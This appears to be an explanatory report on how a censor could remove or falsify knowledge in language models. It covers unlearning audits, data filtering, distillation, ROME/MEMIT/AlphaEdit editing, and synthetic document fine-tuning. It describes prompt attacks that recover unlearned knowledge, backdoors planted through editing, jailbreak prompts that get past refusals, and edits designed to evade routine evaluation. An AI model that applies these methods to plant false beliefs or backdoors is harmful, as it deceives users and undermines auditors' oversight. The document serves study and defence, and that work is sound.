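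People who can use a model but not retrain it have weaker tools for auditing it. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a framework for auditing with such tools. It covers six unlearning methods and three sets of material: the Harry Potter books, TOFU's invented authors, and real public figures. Five of its auditing techniques work through the prompt. One tells the model to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", another supplies example questions with their answers, and others search automatically for a string of text that makes the model comply. A sixth needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. It adds random noise to the name of the forgotten subject, measures how the model's internal activity changes, and feeds that change back in while the model answers.

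The scores below measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Material and unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best audit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, an unlearned model that other researchers had released | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 |
| Public figures, training to refuse | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 |
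| Public figures, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.538 |
| Invented authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.304 |

Training a model to refuse left its knowledge fully intact, and the obedient-agent prompt was enough to bring it out. After gradient ascent, only techniques that optimise an attack or alter the model's internal activity recovered much of the knowledge. The Harry Potter figures come from just 35 questions, which Chen and colleagues chose because the original and unlearned models answered them differently.

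There are two reasons to be cautious about NPO's impressive result in the last row. The model had learned about the invented authors in a brief extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such material may overestimate how well unlearning holds. Also, when Chen and colleagues used NPO on real public figures, the same Llama 3 model scored 0.869 afterwards, higher than before, so with those settings it had not unlearned them at all.

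Other audits differ on how much unlearned knowledge prompting can recover. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods in three families of models and found that RMU held up well, while models treated with another method, ELM, reached 57.3% accuracy when the prompt contained filler text in Hindi. Doshi and Cooper Stickland found RMU less robust. In their tests of RMU and one other method, rephrasing a question or giving five examples could raise accuracy on the unlearned material more than tenfold. A model can also pass every test of its outputs and still retain the knowledge, as *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found by examining internal activity.

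*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) evaluated ten unlearning methods across six datasets. Its framework, inspired by "proof of ignorance", needs no retrained model for comparison. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning could succeed under this test. Methods such as gradient ascent, which deliberately worsen the model's fit to the target data, failed to unlearn that data and damaged the model. Methods that estimate each example's influence on the weights and subtract it also failed, even when they came with a formal certificate.

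Ye and colleagues test whether specific data still influence a model, which matters for privacy, while Lee and colleagues measure how fast a whole ability returns. The success of fine-tuning in the first study therefore doesn't contradict the second. A historical episode that appears in thousands of documents is more like an ability than one person's record, so Lee and colleagues' less optimistic result is the relevant one. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge.

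Suppression is often enough for a censor who runs a closed service, because users can't retrain the model and few will try adversarial prompts. With an open-weight model, anyone who suspects a gap and has a handful of the missing facts can run Deeb and Roger's test, so a censor who expects this has reason to look for a more permanent method.

### Leaving the topic out of pre-training

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave documents containing it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* did this for biological threats in models with 6.9 billion weights. A language model first listed key terms from some 24,000 relevant papers. A strict filter then discarded every document containing two or more of these terms, while a milder one passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as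 training.

The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps, the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. The researchers note that this is still not much training in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and they expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text than computing power. Text about 4 June is easy to get, since large libraries outside China have many books on it. An outsider could therefore teach a filtered open-weight model about the massacre, but would first have to realise that the topic was missing.

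To remove a topic from an existing model by filtering, a developer has to pay for a new pre-training run, which unlearning avoids. If the developer is about to train a new model anyway, filtering adds almost no expense, and an inspector will have no earlier checkpoint with the knowledge to compare it to.

The strong filter discarded 8.42% of the pre-training documents, most of which can't have been about weapons. A list of words connected with 4 June would have the same problem, as "Beijing", "square" and "students" appear together in many travel guides. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. In tests with medical knowledge, this damaged the unwanted subject as much as document filtering did and damaged other subjects less. It also worked better in larger models, where learning medicine took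 7,000 times as much compute. The method still worked with imperfect labels if the developer trained the model for long enough. These results weaken the hope that the size of modern training data would stop a censor.

The *Deep Ignorance* researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, it would probably be better at keeping the date, place and death toll of a massacre out of a model than at giving the model a favourable attitude to the government. The researchers also tested whether adding documents with false biology would help. It did not, and training on such documents often raised a filtered model's score on the test. They suspect that the documents, which they had generated one by one, did not form a coherent false account.

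A developer can also keep the documents in the training data but confine what the model learns from them to a reserved set of weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), text on the unwanted topic can change only these weights, and the model learns to handle all other text without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. One training run could yield both a model with the topic and one without it, which would be useful to a company that sells in countries with different rules.

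### Training a new model on an unlearned one

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues found that it also turns suppression into something close to removal. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then trained a student that started from random weights. The student learned to copy the teacher's behavior without acquiring the knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights. When they later taught these students the unwanted material, some learned it almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. A teacher that had unlearned badly passed its faults on to the student.

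Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. The student's starting weights are

θ_start = (1 − m) · θ_unlearned + m · s · N

where N is random noise, s sets the strength of the noise, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher m makes the removal more durable and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, the procedure was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

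Those results come from small models that Lee and colleagues trained themselves. They also used a milder setting to remove hazardous knowledge from Google's existing Gemma-2-2B model. The knowledge came back more slowly than with unlearning alone, but the MMLU score dropped by an average of 4.88%. They attribute the drop to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training, and expect that a developer with more resources would lose less.

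A developer that already distils its large model into the small one most people use could unlearn a topic first at little extra cost. The small model would then lack the topic, while the large one could still have it. But keeping both models creates a risk. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* showed that someone who can query both the old and the new model can use the old one to extract some of the removed data, even if the new one was retrained from scratch without that data.

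### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

None of these techniques stops a model from using information in its prompt. This ability, known as in-context learning, doesn't depend on whether the weights contain the same information. A user can therefore restore missing knowledge by describing it in the prompt, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning". They conclude that regulating content also requires filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

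*Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology papers. The filtered models did well once the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. A chatbot that can search the web retrieves such passages automatically, so a censor must then rely on filters for much of its work, and it could have used those from the start.

Circuit breaking can also make a model bad at reading about a topic. The same researchers added this method, which scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen material much as RMU does. Their models then had trouble answering correctly even when the prompt included the abstract, although none withstood further training on the subject combined with a supplied passage. This protection is awkward for a censor, because a student who pastes in a page about the massacre and gets a useless summary can compare it with the page.

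The researchers also see an advantage in a model that lacks knowledge of a topic but can still use text about it. A company could connect the model to a database that only trusted users, such as vetted biologists, can access. A government could do the same with history, letting its officials ask about 1989 while everyone else used a model that had never learned about it.

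## How knowledge editing replaces a single fact

Unlearning removes an answer but gives the developer little control over what the model produces instead, whereas knowledge editing supplies the replacement. Suppose a censor wants a model to state that Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, won the prize for literature. On a small model, that edit takes little time or compute. Avoiding changes to the other facts stored in the model about Liu and people like him is harder, and the old fact often stays in the weights.

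### A layer as a store of keys and values

The best-known editing methods rest on a particular view of a model's feed-forward sublayers. Each of these sublayers contains two matrices of weights, K and V. Leaving out a constant, it computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the rows of K keys and the rows of V values. The product x · Kᵀ measures how strongly the text matches each key. The sublayer then adds up the values, multiplying each one by the strength of its match.

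To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 pieces of text that best matched each one. The students recognised at least one pattern for every key. One key matched text about television shows, and another matched phrases ending in a time range. But a typical piece of text activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it. An editor therefore can't expect to find Liu's prize stored in a single row of V.

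*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the whole list of match strengths as one key, k. The second matrix, turned on its side and here called W, converts this key into one value, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that in the middle layers the key encodes a subject, such as Liu Xiaobo, and the value encodes what the model recalls about that subject. To change a fact, the editor changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

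### ROME step by step

The editor must first choose a layer. Meng and colleagues did this with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", so the model is less likely to answer "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore the model's internal state at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability of "Seattle" comes back.

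In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. In this region the feed-forward sublayers mattered much more than attention, the part of each layer that copies information between tokens.

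ROME uses one default layer per model, such as layer 6 in the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, so an editor doesn't repeat this search for every fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions how much the tracing contributes, and its subtitle refers to "surprising differences" between locating facts and editing them.

Next, the editor computes the subject's key, k₁. It runs about 50 short texts through the model, each with a different random opening and ending in "Liu Xiaobo", and averages the keys that the chosen layer produces at the last token of the name.

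The third step is to find a value, v₁, that makes the model give the new answer. A search program replaces the layer's normal output with a list of numbers and adjusts them until "literature" becomes the likely continuation of "Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Prize for". It also penalises changes to how the model completes "Liu Xiaobo is a", so that the model still describes the same man. The weights stay fixed during the search.

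Finally, the editor adds a matrix to W:

W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁).

The term v₁ − Wk₁ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the layer now produces. Multiplying this column by a row of numbers gives a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. C summarises the keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. Among all the changes to W that make it map k₁ to exactly v₁, the formula gives the one that disturbs the layer's other stored pairs least in total.

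### An edit small enough to check by hand

If every direction is equally common among the other keys, C drops out. The formula then becomes the simpler version that Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, use to explain ROME:

W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁).

Take a layer with only two inputs and two outputs, and let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], written row by row. The key (1, 0) produces the value (2, 0), and the editor wants (0, 3). The gap is (−2, 3). Multiplying it by the row (1, 0) gives [[−2, 0], [3, 0]], and dividing by k₁ᵀk₁ = 1 changes nothing. Adding this to W gives

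W′ = [[0, 0], [3, 1]].

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 4) |
| (0.1, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (0, 1.3) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the target, so its value does not change. The key (1, 1) overlaps with the target, so its value moves by the full gap, from (2, 1) to (0, 4), even though the edit was not meant to change it. The key in the last row overlaps less, and its value moves by a tenth of the gap. In general, the value for any other key q moves by the gap multiplied by (k₁ · q) / (k₁ · k₁).

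An edit is selective if it changes the answer to the chosen question, however the user phrases it, and changes no other answer. Selectivity is limited because two subjects whose keys overlap will share part of an edit. Meng and colleagues expect this spillover mainly among closely related subjects, so editing a fact about Liu Xiaobo is more likely to disturb a model's answers about another imprisoned writer than its answers about tin.

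ROME's choice of key also makes it difficult to change only one fact about a person. In "Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Prize for" and "Liu Xiaobo was born in", the model processes the name before the rest of the sentence, so the edited layer receives the same key in both. The changed value therefore has to work for every sentence that begins with Liu's name. Only the search for v₁ protects the model's other answers about him, and it directly checks just one of them.

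Each edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Our censor would still need a separate edit to change how the model completes "The 2010 Nobel Peace Prize went to".

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about neighbouring subjects, to measure selectivity. They tested 7,500 of the statements on GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time. After editing with ROME, the model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, it rated the right answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training on the false statement also reached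 100%, but cut the score for neighbours to 40.4%. When they used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics.

### Editing more than one fact

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes thousands together. It puts their keys side by side in a matrix K₁, puts the gaps between wanted and current values in a matrix R, and adds

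Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to W, where C₀ again summarises the keys of existing knowledge. ROME insists on producing the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones. It also divides the work among several layers, six of them in GPT-J, so that each changes only a little. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions as intended, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, practically the same as before. When the researchers made the same edits one after another with ROME, accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

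AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), restricts an edit to directions at right angles to the protected keys. In the two-by-two example, suppose the editor protects the key (1, 1). The only direction at right angles to it is (1, −1), so the change must be the gap (−2, 3) times the row (1, −1). This gives W′ = [[0, 2], [3, −2]]. The target now produces (0, 3) and the key (1, 1) still produces (2, 1), but the value for (0, 1) has moved to (2, −2). If the editor also protected (0, 1), no direction would be left for the edit.

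Real layers have thousands of directions, so they have far more room, but it is still limited. Fang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit leaves protected knowledge unchanged. In practice, they estimate the protected knowledge from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat a direction as unused if the sample barely uses it. The proof therefore doesn't cover facts that the sample fails to represent.

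MEND instead trains small additional networks on many example edits, as *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) describes. These networks take the gradient that ordinary training on a new fact would use and turn it into a more targeted change, which takes effect in a single step. Once the networks are trained, each edit is very quick. But they are tied to the model weights they were trained on, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that MEND deteriorates as successive edits move the model away from those weights, until it can no longer edit at all. *PropMEND* (2025) extends the method so that edits carry over better to related facts.

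### Cost and success

In their position paper on the risks of editing, Youssef and colleagues collect figures to show how little an attacker needs. Most methods need only one example per edit. Changing ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights takes less than 7 seconds with MEND, once its networks are trained, and almost 170 seconds with MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeds on 99.8% of a standard set of questions. These are older results on small models, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019.

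Newer measurements show similar speeds. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J, or roughly three seconds per fact, and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model, or roughly one second per fact.

Success now depends more on the model. In 2026, Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 changes to each of several recent models. Qwen2.5-3B preferred the new answer in 99.8% of cases, but Phi-3 did so in only 49% and Gemma-2 in 45%, about the same as guessing between the two answers. They suspect that the design of these two models is responsible. Phi-3 merges matrices that the editing software is built to find separately, and Gemma-2 rescales the output of the feed-forward sublayer, so an added matrix no longer has the calculated effect. These differences would stop a redistributor who relies on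 ready-made software, but a developer knows its own model's design and could adapt the method.

The largest model in any of these tests has 20 billion weights, far fewer than leading chatbots probably have. The tests are good evidence that editing small models takes few resources and works on direct questions, but extending this conclusion to the most widely used models requires extrapolation.

### Damage to the rest of the model

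There is evidence for the objection that editing ruins models, so that users would notice. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. Just one ROME edit raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases to over a million, at which point the model is useless.

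*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited repeatedly first lose other facts gradually and then break down. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME, and a single bad edit was less likely to break the model, but some MEMIT edits failed to take effect.

Later methods and newer models appear to avoid much of this damage. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, a ROME edit raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2 only from 9.46 to 9.59, and that of Qwen2.5 from 7.43 to 8.07. Fang and colleagues tested a longer series of 2,000 edits on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Afterwards the model rated the new answer as more likely in 64% of cases with ROME, 66% with MEMIT and 99% with AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit still lowered the score for neighbouring subjects from 89% to 68%.

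Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these AlphaEdit scores and then kept editing. Performance held until about 3,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested chose the new answer over the old one about half the time. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. GPT-J had recovered most of its editing success by then, which Suresh and Hariharan could not explain.

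Suresh and Hariharan also found that after the original 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text while scoring as well as Fang and colleagues had reported. This is possible because the main scores only compare the probabilities of two short answers and don't require the model to write a sentence. They could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published software caused the incoherence. Until someone determines the cause, a high score after thousands of edits is weak evidence that users wouldn't notice anything wrong.

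The objection is therefore much stronger against a censor who wants to rewrite thousands of facts in one model than against one who changes a dozen facts in a recent model and discards any edit that visibly goes wrong.

### Whether the old fact is still there

An edited model may give the new answer to a plain question but return to the old one when other text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They tested edited models by putting one of three texts before the question: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, or another question containing the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 returned to the old answer.

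| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which they had already seen such reversals, so reversal rates for edits in general are presumably lower. Each of the added texts contains the old answer, so a model could be copying it. However, they traced the reversals to particular attention components in the later layers and found that these components' weights encode the original fact, which is evidence against copying. Edits made with AlphaEdit, the best of these methods at protecting other knowledge, were among the easiest to reverse with the first two texts.

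A censor can tolerate the weakness of superficial edits, because a student who believes that Liu won the literature prize has no reason to ask whether it was the peace prize. The weakness matters more if the chatbot searches the web, because a retrieved page about the peace prize could have the same effect as the Wikipedia summary.

Holmov and colleagues looked for the old fact without mentioning it in the prompt. They suspected that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them, and that all edits do so through the same small part of the edited matrix. To test this, they trained a mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that switches off chosen weights. Training rewarded masks that made the old answer more likely than the new one again, switched off few weights, and kept the model's other behaviour close to that of the original. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits and then applied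 it to 1,700 edits not used in training.

For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, a mask that switched off 10% of the weights in the edited matrix restored the model's preference for the old answer in 82% of the new cases. The figure was 79% for Llama-3.2 and 68% for Qwen2.5, where the mask had to switch off 15% of the weights. MEMIT edits gave similar results, between 70% and 78%. The mask contains no information about these particular facts and can only remove weights, so the old answers must have survived the edits.

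Holmov and colleagues also explain why editing a single layer can change a model's answer, even though earlier research found that models can retrieve the same fact by several routes. In their view, the edit leaves the other routes intact but overwhelms them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributes about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally would to the old one. Attention in the later layers carries this oversized signal to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The mask removes the excess, and the model gives the old answer again. When the researchers switched the mask on before editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that ROME depends heavily on this mechanism.

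The new cases covered the same ten kinds of fact as the training cases, so the mask may work less well on other kinds. With the mask applied, the ROME-edited model's top prediction matched the original model's in only 66% to 77% of the new cases. The researchers did not test AlphaEdit or MEND. But Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, also recovered many old answers from edited weights using a different method, so the conclusion that ROME usually suppresses facts does not depend on the mask alone.

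A censor who publishes an edited open-weight model is therefore handing out the original fact along with the false one.

### Harmful edits in experiments

Researchers have already tested deliberately harmful edits in the laboratory. Several of the experiments that Youssef and colleagues review in their position paper used ROME. In one, researchers inserted medical misinformation such as "Boiled garlic water cures COVID-19", and found that everyday false claims like this were easier to insert than specialist ones about cell biology. In the same work, inserting one sexist sentence into Llama 3 made its answers more biased on most other subjects they tested, including ones unrelated to sex. A censor's edit meant to change one opinion may therefore alter others in ways that attract attention.

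Another team used editing to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a chosen word appears in the prompt. This took 15 examples and two minutes, and the backdoor survived further training. In a third experiment, researchers edited false facts into a model, trained it to be more persuasive, and then had it talk to unedited models. The false facts spread to those models, and spread further as the conversation went on.

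*EditRisk-Bench*, by Mao, Lin and colleagues, combined such tests in one benchmark in May 2026. It covers misinformation, bias and unsafe advice, with 5,936 test cases for misinformation alone. For each case, the researchers insert the harmful statement into the model, ask about it directly and in related wordings, and check whether the edit changed answers that should have stayed the same.

On the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, ROME raised the share of direct questions that the model answered with the false statement from 22% to 99%. For related wordings, such as another name for the subject, the share rose to 58%. For questions that combined the false fact with other facts, the share that the model answered in line with the edit rose only from 16% to 21%.

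Mao and colleagues describe these attacks as hard to detect because the model's scores on four general tests hardly changed after five edits. On one reading comprehension test, the score fell from 62.2% to 61.1%. Yet in their results, only 42% of the answers that a ROME edit should have left unchanged stayed the same. General tests cover thousands of subjects, nearly all of them far from the edit, so they can easily miss damage close to it. This supports the worry that a routine evaluation would not reveal an edit, but the 42% figure also shows that ROME is much less selective than a careful censor would want.

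WISE, which stores new facts in a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, did far better in the same test. It succeeded on every direct question and changed none of the answers that should have stayed the same. But the censor would have to ship the extra memory with the model, and an inspector with white-box access could look for it.

The benchmark also includes GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which adopted false facts even more readily than the smaller models in most comparable tests. But for these two models, Mao and colleagues put the false facts in the prompt rather than editing the weights. A chatbot's operator can already insert false facts this way by rewriting the system prompt.

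## Whether viewpoints and historical episodes can be rewritten

An edit that changes Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Prize from peace to literature replaces an atomic fact, which is a single answer to a question about who, what or when. Censors often want to change historical episodes or viewpoints too, and success with atomic facts shows little about whether they can. An episode consists of many facts connected by causes, witnesses and consequences, so every fact the editor leaves alone can contradict the new version. A viewpoint, such as the opinion that a government was right to use force, has no single true answer or sentence to replace.

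### What a consistent rewriting has to change

Take an invented event. On 9 March 1974, soldiers in the port of Kessary shot dead 43 striking dockworkers. The government now wants a chatbot to say that they died in a warehouse fire. A consistent rewriting would have to change at least the following:

| Part of the record | What the model has learned | What the new version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The strike ended on the day of the shooting, and the city holds a vigil every 9 March | Another reason for the strike to end that day, and a vigil for fire victims |
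| Biographies | The union's leader fled abroad, a general resigned, and a photographer won a prize for pictures of the bodies | New reasons for the exile, the resignation and the prize |
| Later events | Foreign dockworkers boycotted the country's ships, and the government lost the next election | Another cause for the boycott and the defeat |
| Other languages | Newspapers across the border write of "the Kessary massacre" | The same fire in every language, and an explanation of the name |
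| Source documents | Autopsy reports describe bullet wounds | Different findings, or a story about forgery |

If the editor changes only the cause of death, the model may describe a fire in one answer and bullet wounds in the next. The editor also has to leave many other facts unchanged, such as the general's birthplace and the other strikes of 1974. A censor who only wants users to be unsure what happened could accept an imperfect edit, since a few contradictions would also create doubt.

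### Questions that depend on an edited fact

Researchers call an edit's influence on related facts its ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) separates positive ripple effects, which are changes that should follow from an edit, from negative ones, which damage facts that should stay the same. If an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. The paper finds that related facts can be hard to change together, and that even a modest edit can corrupt nearby facts that should be preserved. Both problems should be worse for an episode like Kessary, where the facts to change and the facts to keep concern the same few people.

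Two benchmarks from 2023 made these effects measurable. RippleEdits contains about 5,000 edits with questions about related facts, and editing methods that change a model's weights scored below 50% on it, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). MQuAKE contains questions that take several steps to answer. A model edited to name Rishi Sunak as prime minister may answer correctly when asked who holds the office, yet fail to name the prime minister's wife.

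Newer editing methods still often fail to carry an edit through to related facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits scores for 100 edits about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit always produced the new answer when the question used another name for the subject, but got only 21% of the logical consequences right. It correctly answered 48% of the questions that combined the edit with a fact about the new answer, and none of those that referred to the edited subject indirectly, through something else. MEMIT scored the same or lower on every measure.

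Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, blame teaching new facts in isolation. In their method, a language model first writes a short story that explains the change, such as how a company came to appoint a new chief executive. The model under training then writes questions that combine the new fact with things it already knows, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A copy of the model that can read the story answers the questions, and the model under training learns to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story.

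They tested the method on Qwen3-32B with realistic updates, such as new officials and company headquarters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model did not write out its reasoning. The last column uses a separate set of questions, so it is better to compare methods within a column than across columns.

| Method | Direct question, reworded | Question that depends on the new fact | Question that needs two or three new facts |
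|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 |
| Background stories | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |

AlphaEdit scored 96.5% on the direct questions in their original wording, so a tester who asked only those would have judged the edits nearly perfect. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked well until a question required several new facts at once, and rewriting a historical episode requires many.

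A censor can easily write a background story. But the Kessary fire contradicts the autopsies, whereas a new chief executive's appointment doesn't contradict anything that happened before it. *EVEDIT* (2024), an earlier method that also pairs each edit with an explanatory event, filters out changes that no future event could bring about, including the changes to historical facts that a censor of history would want.

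### Training on documents that assume the false account

With synthetic document fine-tuning, the censor doesn't have to list every connected fact. The developer writes several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, plans and drafts thousands of them, and revises each draft to match the description. Finally, the developer trains the target model on these documents as if they were more pre-training data. For the Kessary fire, they might include a fire brigade's annual report, a widow's memoir and a lecture on storing chemicals. Each would mention the fire as common knowledge, so none would have to deny the shooting.

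Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, studied this method for safety purposes, such as replacing a model's knowledge of weapons with harmless nonsense. They mainly used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and usually trained it on 40,000 documents. Four of their twelve false claims were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), and four were about earlier events. One of the earlier events was the death of Jordan Neely, a homeless man whom Daniel Penny put in a chokehold on a New York subway train in 2023. In the false version, Penny helped Neely through a mental breakdown. The other four claims contradicted basic knowledge. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

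The trained models answered in line with most of the false claims, and did so about equally often in several other languages. They favored the false claims least when the researchers showed them both accounts and asked which was more likely to be true. On that test, the models chose the true account more often when the false claim was less plausible. Haiku solved physics problems with the false law of gravity, but rejected that law when shown both versions.

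Wang and colleagues also taught Haiku false instructions for dangerous tasks, such as a Molotov cocktail made with orange juice and baking soda. When they got past the model's refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples, it almost always gave the false instructions. An auditor who used the same method on a model that had been taught a false history might get the censor's version and mistake it for the hidden truth.

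### How deeply models accept the false account

Researchers often say that such a model "believes" the claim, meaning that its behavior is consistent with the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* warns that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies that can conflict, rather than a single belief that a tester could check.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured several of these tendencies in *Believe It or Not*. They inserted 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd, one at a time into the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They compared training on synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts. One group of tests checked whether the model used the claim in related work, such as writing code or roughly estimating a quantity that depends on it. Another put the model under pressure, for instance by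 telling it that its training had included something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The system prompts worked well in related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim under pressure. With synthetic documents, the model used most of the claims in related tasks and defended them under pressure. Although the documents were all in English, the model gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

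One of the claims comes close to rewriting a historical episode. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights, with 59% against it. In the false account, the amendment passed by 52% to 48% because of high turnout in rural counties, and a ban on abortion after six weeks took effect at once. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, but it repeated the false result and the immediate ban. When the second model objected that such a narrow vote was unlikely to have such immediate effects, the first model attributed the result to rural turnout. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result.

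AlphaEdit failed here because it links one subject to one answer, so the researchers had to break the story into single sentences. A short sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other sentences. A longer sentence mixes the extra words into the key that the edit relies on. Adding many more paraphrases of each sentence did not reliably help.

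Synthetic documents cost more than such an edit but are still cheap. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. Models usually started to give the false answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The variety of the documents mattered most for related tasks, while naming respected institutions in them made little difference. A notice at the top saying that the document was false weakened only the most absurd claims.

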